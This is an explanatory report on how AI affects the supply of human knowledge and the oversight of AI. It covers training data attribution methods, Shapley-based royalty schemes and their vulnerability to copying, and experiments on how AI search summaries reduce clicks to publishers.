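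In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks, where it is hard to verify. In their first test of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, so the gap may narrow. The gap is in performance rather than in the need for data, but the two are linked. A model can practise only as fast as something can mark its attempts, and in open-ended work a person usually does the marking.

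For some subjects, a model cannot get the information it lacks through practice. It cannot work out by reasoning what a town council decided last night or whether a new phone gets hot in a pocket. Someone has to be there and report it, unless a sensor or an official record covers it. Accounts of living with a particular illness have to come from people who have it. Tastes also change, so a model that learned what diners liked from 2023 reviews needs newer ones to learn whether they have since grown tired of it.

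Programming has lost an enormous amount of public human contribution, but Stack Overflow's decline looks less serious for AI developers than its size would suggest, because programming is one of the subjects in which models can best do without such contributions. A model that can run code can install a new library, try it and read the error messages, which covers much of what a forum answer would have contained. It is less likely to find a fault that appears only on one company's servers under heavy load. Models have no similar substitute for a local newspaper's reporting, so an equally large fall there would harm future models much more.

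AI companies also have fresh human data that the public lacks, in their users' conversations with chatbots. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's real interactions with AI systems to become increasingly valuable. A programmer who takes a bug to a chatbot instead of a forum shows the company what is going wrong in new software, and often whether the suggested fix worked. If the company can train on those conversations, it may lose little when people stop posting on the forum. Academics, smaller developers and anyone who wants to check the chatbot's answers can no longer see the question or the replies.

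### What people need in order to check AI

Human oversight means people checking, correcting and evaluating AI systems, and it requires evidence that does not come from the systems themselves. If a chatbot and a reference website each get 10% of questions about drug interactions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same question only about 1% of the time, so agreement between them is good evidence. But if the same chatbot wrote the website's pages, the two will share their errors, and agreement is no evidence that an answer is right. Visokay and colleagues found that government and university sites contain much less AI text than commercial ones, so they remain better places to check an answer.

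Many answers have no reference to check against, so a person has to judge them. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses what happens when an outside checker, either a person or a better model, screens each round of synthetic data. The checker prevents collapse, but in the long run the model moves towards what the checker knows. Unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse. The proof covers only a simple statistical model, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a chatbot. Still, it suggests that the choice of judges matters, because a model that learns from poorly informed raters will tend to end up with their mistakes.

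The raters' judgements also have to be their own. Raters who are paid per rating can work faster by asking a chatbot which answer is better, and the developer then pays for a model's opinion instead of a human's. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that some Stack Overflow users used chatbots to write answers, but those users were unpaid volunteers. This is only indirect evidence about paid raters, who have more to gain from speed but whose employers can check on them. Even raters who work without a chatbot may not be fully independent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with ChatGPT significantly affected people's opinions.

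Evaluators also need new test questions. A model may have trained on a published question and its answer, so a high score may show memory rather than ability. In subjects with checkable answers, a program can write some new questions and mark the responses. For open-ended work, experts have to set the task and read the results, as the reviewers did for Kapoor and colleagues.

Developers pay for ratings and tests, but the fee for an expert's time does not cover the years she spent becoming an expert. Developers rely on universities, employers and communities to keep producing people who can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

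### Loss of skill

The evidence on whether AI weakens people's abilities is mixed. In their introduction, Acemoglu and colleagues describe work by Kosmyna and colleagues, who found that people writing with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well and produced more similar texts. Gerlich found lower creativity among users of language models, especially younger ones. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI helped customer service agents by giving them background information on the problems they were handling.

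Forgetting an essay that a chatbot helped to write is very different from losing the ability to judge a chatbot's work. A radiology study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite is more relevant to oversight, because it found that experts often misinterpreted AI recommendations. But this difficulty in using AI doesn't show that the experts had become less skilled.

Skill could also decline because fewer people acquire it. In an economic model by Ide, firms automate entry-level tasks, so beginners miss the chance to learn from experienced colleagues, and long-term growth can suffer. This is a theoretical result, and measuring the effect would require following beginners for years.

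### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use a mathematical model to ask what would happen if AI led a whole community to put less effort into learning. In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort. An engineer who tracks down a strange bug repairs her own system and also learns something that would help others, but only the repair benefits her much. People who write for free online face the same gap between private reward and public value.

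The AI in the model gives advice about the particular case. People respond by making less effort, and the general knowledge that came as a by-product of that effort dwindles. Older knowledge also becomes less useful as the world changes. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, *E* the community's total effort, *k* the knowledge that each unit of effort adds, and *d* the rate at which the world changes. The next period's stock is

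*X*′ = 1 / (1/(*X* + *kE*) + *d*)

Suppose the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is 5 and *d* is 0.1. If people's effort adds 5, the next stock is 1/(1/10 + 0.1) = 5, so knowledge holds steady. If their effort adds nothing, the stock falls to 3.3 and then to 2.5. The decline can reinforce itself, because knowing the details of a case is little use to someone who doesn't understand the subject, so people with less general knowledge have less reason to learn.

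In some versions of the model, general knowledge falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. A community can then have a tipping point below which its knowledge disappears instead of recovering, and a sufficiently accurate AI removes any possibility of recovery. Collapse requires people to react very strongly to incentives, cutting their effort by more than about a third when the reward for extra effort falls by 10%. If they react less than that, knowledge still shrinks as AI improves, but it settles above zero. The paper does not estimate how strongly people react in any real community. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of where learning is less likely to collapse.

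In this model, modestly accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI makes them worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a temporary moratorium on AI advice, to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would be a drastic step to base on an untested model, since it would deliberately give patients or investors worse advice. Their result about sharing is a better guide to policy. Pooling more of what people learn, for example through public forums, always improves welfare in the model and makes a collapse of knowledge less likely.

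The basic version of the model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In an extension, AI also makes its own discoveries, so the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although better AI advice still reduces it. They think such discoveries are most plausible in fields where results can be checked, such as mathematics, and expect less from them where verification is slow or expensive.

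Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the people in the model are all alike and that its generations never overlap. Real communities contain older people who pass on what they know, and some people who would study a subject whatever AI could do. In the equation, if a few enthusiasts always add some knowledge, the stock cannot fall to zero, just as it cannot when AI makes its own discoveries. It can still fall a long way, so the objection counts more against total collapse than against gradual erosion. Experienced contributors have been among those leaving Stack Overflow, which suggests that enthusiasts can stop contributing too.

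*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a second theoretical paper, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, examines AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of situations. Systems that learn from local or topic-specific data do reliably improve learning, and replacing several of them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

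## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

To credit or pay the people whose work shaped a model's answers, a developer first has to identify them. Training data attribution tries to measure that influence directly, though people often confuse it with finding text that resembles the output.

### Causing an output and resembling it

Suppose a chatbot writes that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. A search of its training data will find many pages that state this fact, perhaps in the same words. But a page caused the output only if the model would have answered differently, or less confidently, if the developer had left it out. If hundreds of pages state the fact, leaving out any one of them would probably change nothing. A page about other world's fair buildings might have helped a little, even if it never mentions Seattle.

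Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the gap between the passages that state a fact and those estimated to influence a model's output. They trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text, then looked for passages that were sources for 5,415 facts. BM25, a standard keyword search that favours passages sharing rare words with the query, put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts. TrackStar, the researchers' own method for estimating influence, did so for 51.5%.

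The researchers then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer. TrackStar's passages raised it more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's. Adding a passage at the end of training is not quite the same as leaving it out from the start, but the result shows that the passages that best state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model. The two sets overlapped more as models became larger and trained for longer.

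### Training again without the example

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected a model's output is to delete the example, train the model again and compare the two models. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes it as the conceptual gold standard. The method requires the complete training data, the original training procedure and enough computing power to repeat it.

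Measuring an example's effect by retraining without it also requires many repetitions. Two models trained on identical data will differ slightly because of random choices, such as the order of the examples, and those differences can hide the effect of a single example. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check on 50 examples from a training set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, once on the full set and once without each of the 50 examples, making 2,550 training runs. Nobody could do this for a leading model, which is expensive to train even once.

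### Influence functions and TRAK

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a training example were left out, without retraining the model. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

An influence function estimates from the finished model how leaving out a training example would change a prediction. Suppose a model always predicts the average of its ten training numbers, which is 5, and one of those numbers is 14. Without the 14, the model would predict 4, the average of the other nine. The influence function divides the gap between the prediction and the example, 5 − 14 = −9, by the number of examples, ten. By this estimate, leaving out the 14 should move the prediction by about −0.9, to 4.1.

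For a neural network, the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z*′ is

*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the model's error on a piece of text. The gradient ∇*L* lists, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The Hessian *H* measures how quickly the average error over all the training data rises as the weights move, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrain them. The score is high when training on *z* would change the weights in a way that also makes *z*′ more likely.

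The inputs are the trained model, its training data and the output to explain. The researcher estimates *H* from the training data, computes a gradient for every training example and for the output, multiplies them to score each example, and ranks the examples by score. But a model with 8 billion weights has a gradient of 8 billion numbers for each example, and its *H* has 64 billion billion entries. That is too many to store, so every practical method is an approximation.

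The simplest methods ignore *H* and compare the gradients directly. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC treat each layer of the network separately and approximate its part of *H* with much smaller matrices. *TRAK* (2023) uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are, and builds a substitute for *H* from the compressed lists. TrackStar, which develops this approach, reduced each of 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting index took up 87 terabytes. Researchers can reuse the index for any later question.

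The computation has become easier since then. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four high-end graphics processors. Their speed test covered only 512 training sequences, whereas a modern training set can contain billions of documents. Most of the remaining computation is due to the amount of data.

### How reliable the estimates are

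The formula assumes that training has reached the point of lowest error, which rarely happens with neural networks. The usual corrections make the calculation possible, but it then estimates something slightly different from the effect of removing an example. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the scores are useful.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammar rule or fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for test questions that only the full model got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. The figure was 30% for matching "himself" or "herself" to the right noun, where the keyword search method BM25 scored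 100%, and at most 35% for facts.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be real influences. A model can learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", and most of the other highly ranked grammar examples were related in this way. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact named only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Frequent mentions of Paris probably make "Paris" a more likely answer. But an influence score cannot reliably identify who reported the fact, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation.

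Tracing a fact to its source documents is harder when many documents repeat it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught invented facts to a small language model, so they knew which documents had supplied each one. They measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked at the top. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that resembled the question but did not answer it reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero.

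Yu and colleagues found two causes. The methods average scores over a whole document, although only a few of its words state the fact. The usual measure of error also multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. If the model gave a 99% probability to the word that states the fact, that word counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Removing this factor and keeping only the highest-scoring words raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

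Removing the factor also improved TRAK's results on an existing test with real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy dropped by 40%, compared with 8% when the factor was left in. So researchers may be able to improve these methods considerably. But the tests used models given a short period of extra training and answers one token long, which is much simpler than tracing a paragraph back to all of a commercial model's training data.

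Attribution methods can disagree about which training data influenced an output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods across seven models and five tasks. Some used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others compared the meaning or wording of texts. Rankings from different types of method agreed little, and the level of agreement depended on the task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that no method was best at everything. If a company paid people according to one of these rankings, its choice of method could greatly change who got paid.

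### Text matching with OLMoTrace

Text matching is much faster, because it looks only for words that the output and the training data have in common. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool for the OLMo language models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
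2. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, by how closely they match the question and the answer.

The training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens, but an alphabetically sorted index lets the tool find a phrase without reading all of them. Tracing an answer took about 4.5 seconds on average, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks and no graphics processors. An AI judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3, and its scores mostly agreed with a human expert's.

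Liu and colleagues say that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often lost the origin of longer pieces of code after someone renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

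Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) write in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that text matching and influence functions both need access to the training data, which commercial AI services do not disclose. For most widely used models, only the company could run a full trace, and outsiders would have to trust the result.

### Why a source can seem worthless when its group is essential

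Even a perfect measurement of the effect of leaving out one example would not determine what its source deserves. Suppose three news sites publish near-identical reports of a court ruling. Any one of them is enough to teach a model about the ruling, and that knowledge is worth 6 to the developer. If the developer removes any one report, the model still learns about the ruling from the other two, so the loss is 6 − 6 = 0. If the developer removes all three, the loss is 6.

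Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that they may miss cases where only removing a whole group of examples has a measurable effect. For example, a popular fact may appear on thousands of pages, so removing any one of them may have no measurable effect.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, handles this by asking what a source adds to every possible group of the others. If *v*(*S*) is the value of a model trained on a group of sources *S*, the Shapley value of source *i* among *n* sources is

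*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σₖ [1 / C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)] Σₛ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

In this formula, *k* runs from 1 to *n*, and the inner sum covers every group *S* of *k* − 1 sources that leaves out source *i*. C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of such groups. So the formula averages what source *i* adds to groups of each size, then averages over the sizes.

A report of the ruling adds 6 to a group with no other reports, and nothing to a group that already has one or two. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. With a fourth report, each one's Shapley value falls to (6 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in general, each example in a group of redundant examples has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value equal to the group's value divided by the number of copies.

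| Reports of the ruling | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing all | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value takes the whole group into account, but it can still discourage new work. Suppose the first site spent 3 on sending a reporter to court, and the others rewrote her story for almost nothing. If the developer pays each site its Shapley value, the first site would earn 6 without the rewrites but only 2 with them. So it loses money and may not send anyone to the next hearing, which would leave the other sites with nothing to rewrite.

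### A royalty scheme based on Shapley values

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using Shapley values to divide the income from AI outputs. When a model produces a picture *x*, they define the value of a group of copyright owners as

*v*(*S*) = log [*p*ₛ(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)]

where *p*ₛ(*x*) is the probability that a model trained with the group's work would produce that picture, and *p*₀(*x*) is the probability for a model trained without any of the owners' work. If the group's paintings make the picture eight times as likely, they contribute three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. Each owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the total for all the owners, with negative values counted as zero. The developer keeps part of the income. If a user pays 1 dollar and the developer sets aside 30 cents for three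 equally valuable owners, each gets 10 cents.

The researchers tested the scheme with sets of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, training a model on different combinations of them. The artist whose style the output most resembled received the largest share. When a user asked for a mixture of styles, the artists in the mixture received more.

Wang and colleagues also asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos from a model whose copyrighted data came from four other brands. The scheme split the royalty almost equally among the four. They consider this a good result because no owner gets an unfair advantage. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the scheme pays owners even when their work contributed almost nothing to the output.

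Calculating exact shares requires a model for every combination of owners. Four owners make 16 combinations, and 20 make more than a million. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and suggest calculating shares for only a sample of outputs. They expect the shares of very small sources to be tiny and partly random. That would rule out paying Unsplash's 360,000 contributors individually, so a photographer would depend on an agency to pass on her share.

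### Copying and splitting for money

Once scores determine payments, people have a reason to raise their scores. If one of the three news sites in the example publishes its report twice, there are four copies worth 1.5 each. That site now collects 3 instead of 2 although it has added nothing new, and the other two lose 0.5 each. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives a similar example in which one of two sellers of identical data raises its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by selling a second copy. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers the copier's total, and can raise it, whenever additional data become less valuable as the collection grows.

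A data provider can increase its payment by splitting its data between several accounts, even without copying any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two providers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one provider divides its data between two accounts, and the model needs all three parts, each account gets 1/3 and that provider collects 2/3. With nine accounts, it would collect 90%. They prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent people from gaining by opening more accounts.

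A partial solution is to group near-copies together and pay each group as a single source. In simulated attacks that used copies, cheats earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley payments, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping cannot detect someone who divides different work between accounts, because nothing in the work connects them, so a payment system would also need to check who owns each account. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) offers a way to divide value that prevents gains from regrouping the same data, but leaves the copying of other people's valuable data as an open problem.

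Paying by the leave-one-out effect would stop rewarding these copies, but in the news example it would also pay all three sites nothing. A payment rule has to distinguish the reporter from the sites that copied her, but neither measure uses information about who published first.

### What attribution is for

An attribution score in a company's database can affect whether a photographer makes more pictures only if someone turns it into credit or money for her. Attribution can also help readers check an answer, which is valuable even if it doesn't encourage anyone to make more work.

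*Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used free copyright licences, discusses three purposes of naming a source. Doing so shows respect for the source's maker, lets readers examine the evidence, and can send the source visitors who bring in money. Each purpose needs a different kind of trace.

To verify a claim, a reader needs a document that supports it, whether or not that document influenced the model. In Chang and colleagues' tests, keyword search found such documents better than influence estimates did. Links beside an answer, which the next section covers, can let readers check claims without any training data attribution.

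Credit works only if people see it and recognise the name. A developer can easily credit a whole dataset, but a list of millions of web addresses means little to most readers, as Creative Commons points out. The developer may also not know who made what, since one page can contain an article by one person, comments by others and a photograph from an agency.

Paying people may require less precise tracing than crediting them. Wührl and colleagues observe that a blanket licence can pay people without linking their work to particular outputs, whereas people can build a reputation as experts only if others know which contributions are theirs. A company could pay everyone whose work it used, but this would pay the court reporter and the sites that rewrote her story alike.

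People want different things from attribution. A novelist might want payment when a writing assistant suggests her plot, while an academic might let a chatbot use his papers for free if it cites them. Wührl and colleagues therefore propose deciding case by case how attribution should work. The parties identify who is affected and how people will use the model, negotiate what attribution should achieve, and then choose what to trace and how. They could base attribution on similarity to existing work, on causal influence or on a developer's use of the work.

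They also suggest rules for choosing among many possible sources. A system should credit unusual material, not common knowledge, and prefer the oldest source so that people don't gain by making copies. It should also consider how much of the surrounding context the output shares with the source, and choose at random if too many candidates remain. In the earlier example, preferring the oldest source would credit the court reporter, provided the system had reliable publication dates.

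Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that tells users when a suggestion closely resembles an unusual element of someone's book. The author would receive a tiny payment when the notice appears and a larger one if the user keeps the suggestion. Writing a new book could therefore bring in new payments. The scheme would need a way to find similar plots and characters throughout a huge training set, and none exists yet. Negotiations may also favour whoever has more power, as the researchers acknowledge, since large companies can often refuse to bargain.

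### Whether credit keeps people contributing

Credit is much cheaper than payment, so it would help if credit alone were enough. Creative Commons cites research suggesting that creators sometimes value attribution more than money. *Upstream data and data contribution*, a guide to building public AI systems, suggests that people may contribute more data if they can see where a system's data came from, but offers no evidence for this.

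Better evidence comes from field experiments with Wikipedia's volunteer editors. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt gave "barnstars", the site's informal awards, to randomly chosen editors among the most productive 1%. Those editors then did 60% more work than similar editors without one. In *No Praise Without Effort* (2014), the same researchers gave awards to editors with a wider range of activity levels. Only the most productive did more work afterwards, and less active editors who received awards were less likely to stay.

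Gallus (2017) got a better result with newcomers in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*. Randomly chosen new editors who received a purely symbolic award were more likely to keep editing, and the effect lasted for the next four quarters. The awards could hardly have helped their careers, because most editors use pseudonyms.

These experiments show that recognition alone can lead to new work, at least among people who already contribute for free. They do not show that a credit line in a chatbot's answer would have the same effect. A barnstar comes from another editor, usually for particular work, and the rest of the community can see it, whereas a name beside an AI answer is shown to strangers, and the person named may never find out. The experiments also took place on a site that still had its readers, so they cannot show whether credit would make up for losing them.

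A closer equivalent might be a message telling a Stack Overflow contributor that her old answer had helped a chatbot's users 400 times that month. Like the photographer's fixed fee for her archive, the message would not depend on her writing anything new. It could still encourage her to write more, since barnstars also reward past work, and the most productive editors responded to them by doing more. But a message of thanks would not help a photographer cover the cost of making her pictures.

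## Retrieving sources and citing them

Developers can only estimate how much a page in the training data contributed to an answer. A system that retrieves pages has a record of the ones it fetched, so it can show readers links to them, which credit the sources and might bring them visitors.

### From a question to a link

Suppose someone asks an AI search product whether the swimming pool in a town called Millbrook opens on Sundays in winter. Products differ in detail, but most follow six steps:

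1. The system turns the question into one or more searches, such as "Millbrook pool winter opening hours".
2. It looks for matching pages in an index, a stored copy of pages that a crawler has collected. It may match words, as BM25 does, or compare lists of numbers that represent meaning, which could also find a page headed "leisure centre timetable".
3. It ranks the matches by how relevant and reliable they seem, and keeps the best few.
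4. It copies passages from those pages into the model's input, next to the question.
5. The model writes an answer, drawing on the passages and on what it learned in training.
6. The system attaches links. The model may mark the passage behind each sentence as it writes, or a separate program may look for a matching passage afterwards.

The links show where the system found information, which is not always where the information came from. Suppose the local newspaper was the first to report that the pool would close on Sundays. If the ranking favours the council's website, or a site that rewrote the newspaper's story, the model never receives the newspaper's version and cannot cite it.

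A link also doesn't prove that the page caused the sentence. The model may have learned the pool's usual hours in training, and the system may have found a matching page afterwards. Developers can test this in seconds by deleting the page from the input and measuring how much less likely the same answer becomes. Doing the same test for a training example would require retraining the model. With five pages there are only 32 combinations, so a developer could even calculate exact Shapley values. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest Shapley-based systems as one way to value each source's contribution to an AI answer. Duplicates would still be a problem, because three near-identical reports would split the value between them.

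With the same records, a company can count how often it uses a page and pay for each use, which a later section covers. New work can raise the count, because a system can retrieve an article soon after it appears. Publishers can check only part of the count. When OpenAI's ChatGPT-User opens a page to answer someone's question, the visit shows up in the site's own records. When a system reads a copy from an index, the site has no record of it, and its owner has to trust the company's figures.

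### Whether the linked pages support the answer

Readers can use a link to check an answer only if the page supports the sentence beside it. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used human judges to test this on four early AI search products, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, the links fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in an answer, and 74.5% of the links supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate links.

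In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a larger audit, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers.

Both audits tested models that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are probably out of date. They also measured different things, so the two results do not show whether citations improved between 2023 and 2025. A wrong link harms sources as well as readers, because the page that supplied the information gets no credit and another publisher's name appears beside a claim it never made.

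The number of links in an AI summary is a poor guide to their accuracy. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 88% of Google's AI summaries cited at least three sources and 1% cited only one. Few readers find out whether those sources support the text, because few click the links.

### How often people follow the links

Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, with their agreement, then reran their 68,879 Google searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary. About 18% did. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

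The gap between 8% and 15% does not measure the effect of the summaries, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce might not have clicked on anything even without a summary, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website. PPC Land reports that Google made a similar objection, calling the study's set of searches "skewed".

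The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison. It may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, but citations would be an important source of visitors only if the true figure were many times higher.

### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided comparing different searches by randomly choosing who would see the summaries. In January and February 2026, they paid 1,065 US adults to keep an extension in their Chrome browser for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 people and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, for every query.

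The extension recorded when Google would have shown an overview, even if the extension then hid the overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there was one.

Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. People made 0.37 clicks to outside websites per search when overviews appeared, compared with 0.62 when the extension hid them. With overviews, 73% of searches were zero-click, meaning they ended without a visit to any outside website, compared with 54% without overviews. These numbers come from the June revision of the paper, as reported by PPC Land. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that clicks fell by 39.8% and zero-click searches rose by 34.5%.

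The April draft, whose figures differ slightly, breaks down the clicks per search:

| Kind of search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| The overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| The overview was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The groups barely differed on searches without an overview, which is consistent with hiding the overviews having caused the difference on other searches. Almost all of the lost clicks came from searches with overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts most of them. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. In the June revision, the effect was clear for searches seeking information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers detected no effect on searches by people trying to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had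 fewer of those searches to study.

The 39.8% applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches in the April draft, people made 0.52 clicks with overviews and 0.64 without, a fall of about 19%. Overviews did not lead people to search more, so extra searches did not make up for publishers' lost clicks. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

### How many clicks the citations return

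Radsch, who discussed the paper at a seminar, reports in the opinion piece *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) that links inside the overviews supplied about 7% of outbound clicks on searches where overviews appeared. This figure can't be compared directly with Pew's 1%, which is a share of page visits rather than clicks.

In 1,000 searches that trigger an overview, people would click through to outside websites about 620 times if the overview weren't there. With it, they click about 370 times, and about 26 of those clicks (7%) are on the overview's citations. Clicks on the ordinary results therefore fall from about 620 to 344, a loss of 276. To make up for that loss, people would have to click on citations roughly ten times as often.

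Even then, the visitors might go to different sites. A site that ranked first but wasn't cited would get none back, while a cited site that ranked twentieth would gain some.

### What the experiment can and cannot tell

Users did not seem to miss the overviews. In a survey after the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. The survey is weaker evidence than the click counts. In Seufert's interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said that people may have saved a little effort on each search and forgotten it by the end of the experiment. The survey could detect a large change, since the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

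The participants were all Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had done a minimum amount of recent browsing. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 3,710 people who started the first questionnaire, 1,065 entered the study. The experiment did not include phones, where most people search and where Radsch expects the effect to be larger. The loss of clicks was greater among people over 37 and people comfortable with AI tools, so a different mix of users could give a different figure.

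The experiment lasted only two weeks, and over a longer period people may learn to scroll past overviews or come to rely on them more. About 60% of participants kept the extension afterwards, and the researchers then swapped the two main groups, so that people who had seen overviews had them hidden. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent with those of the first two weeks.

The results from AI Mode are much less certain. Many people in that group dropped out or installed other extensions to get the normal results back. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. The people who stayed may differ from those who left, so the random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Participants in the group also had to use AI Mode for every search, even just to find a particular website, whereas most people can choose when to use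 it.

The direction of the difference still matters, because Google says AI Mode now has more than a billion monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. The researchers also found fewer clicks per search even though they counted a whole conversation as one search and added up all the clicks within it, which should have made the figure higher.

### Search visits to Wikipedia

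The experiment followed a small group of people across many websites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan instead used Wikipedia's public records to track visits from search engines to about half a million of its articles.

Google made AI Overviews part of its normal US search page in May 2024 but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers therefore compared English articles with their German or French versions from December 2023 to December 2024. The German comparison covers 499,927 articles, and the French comparison covers 530,873.

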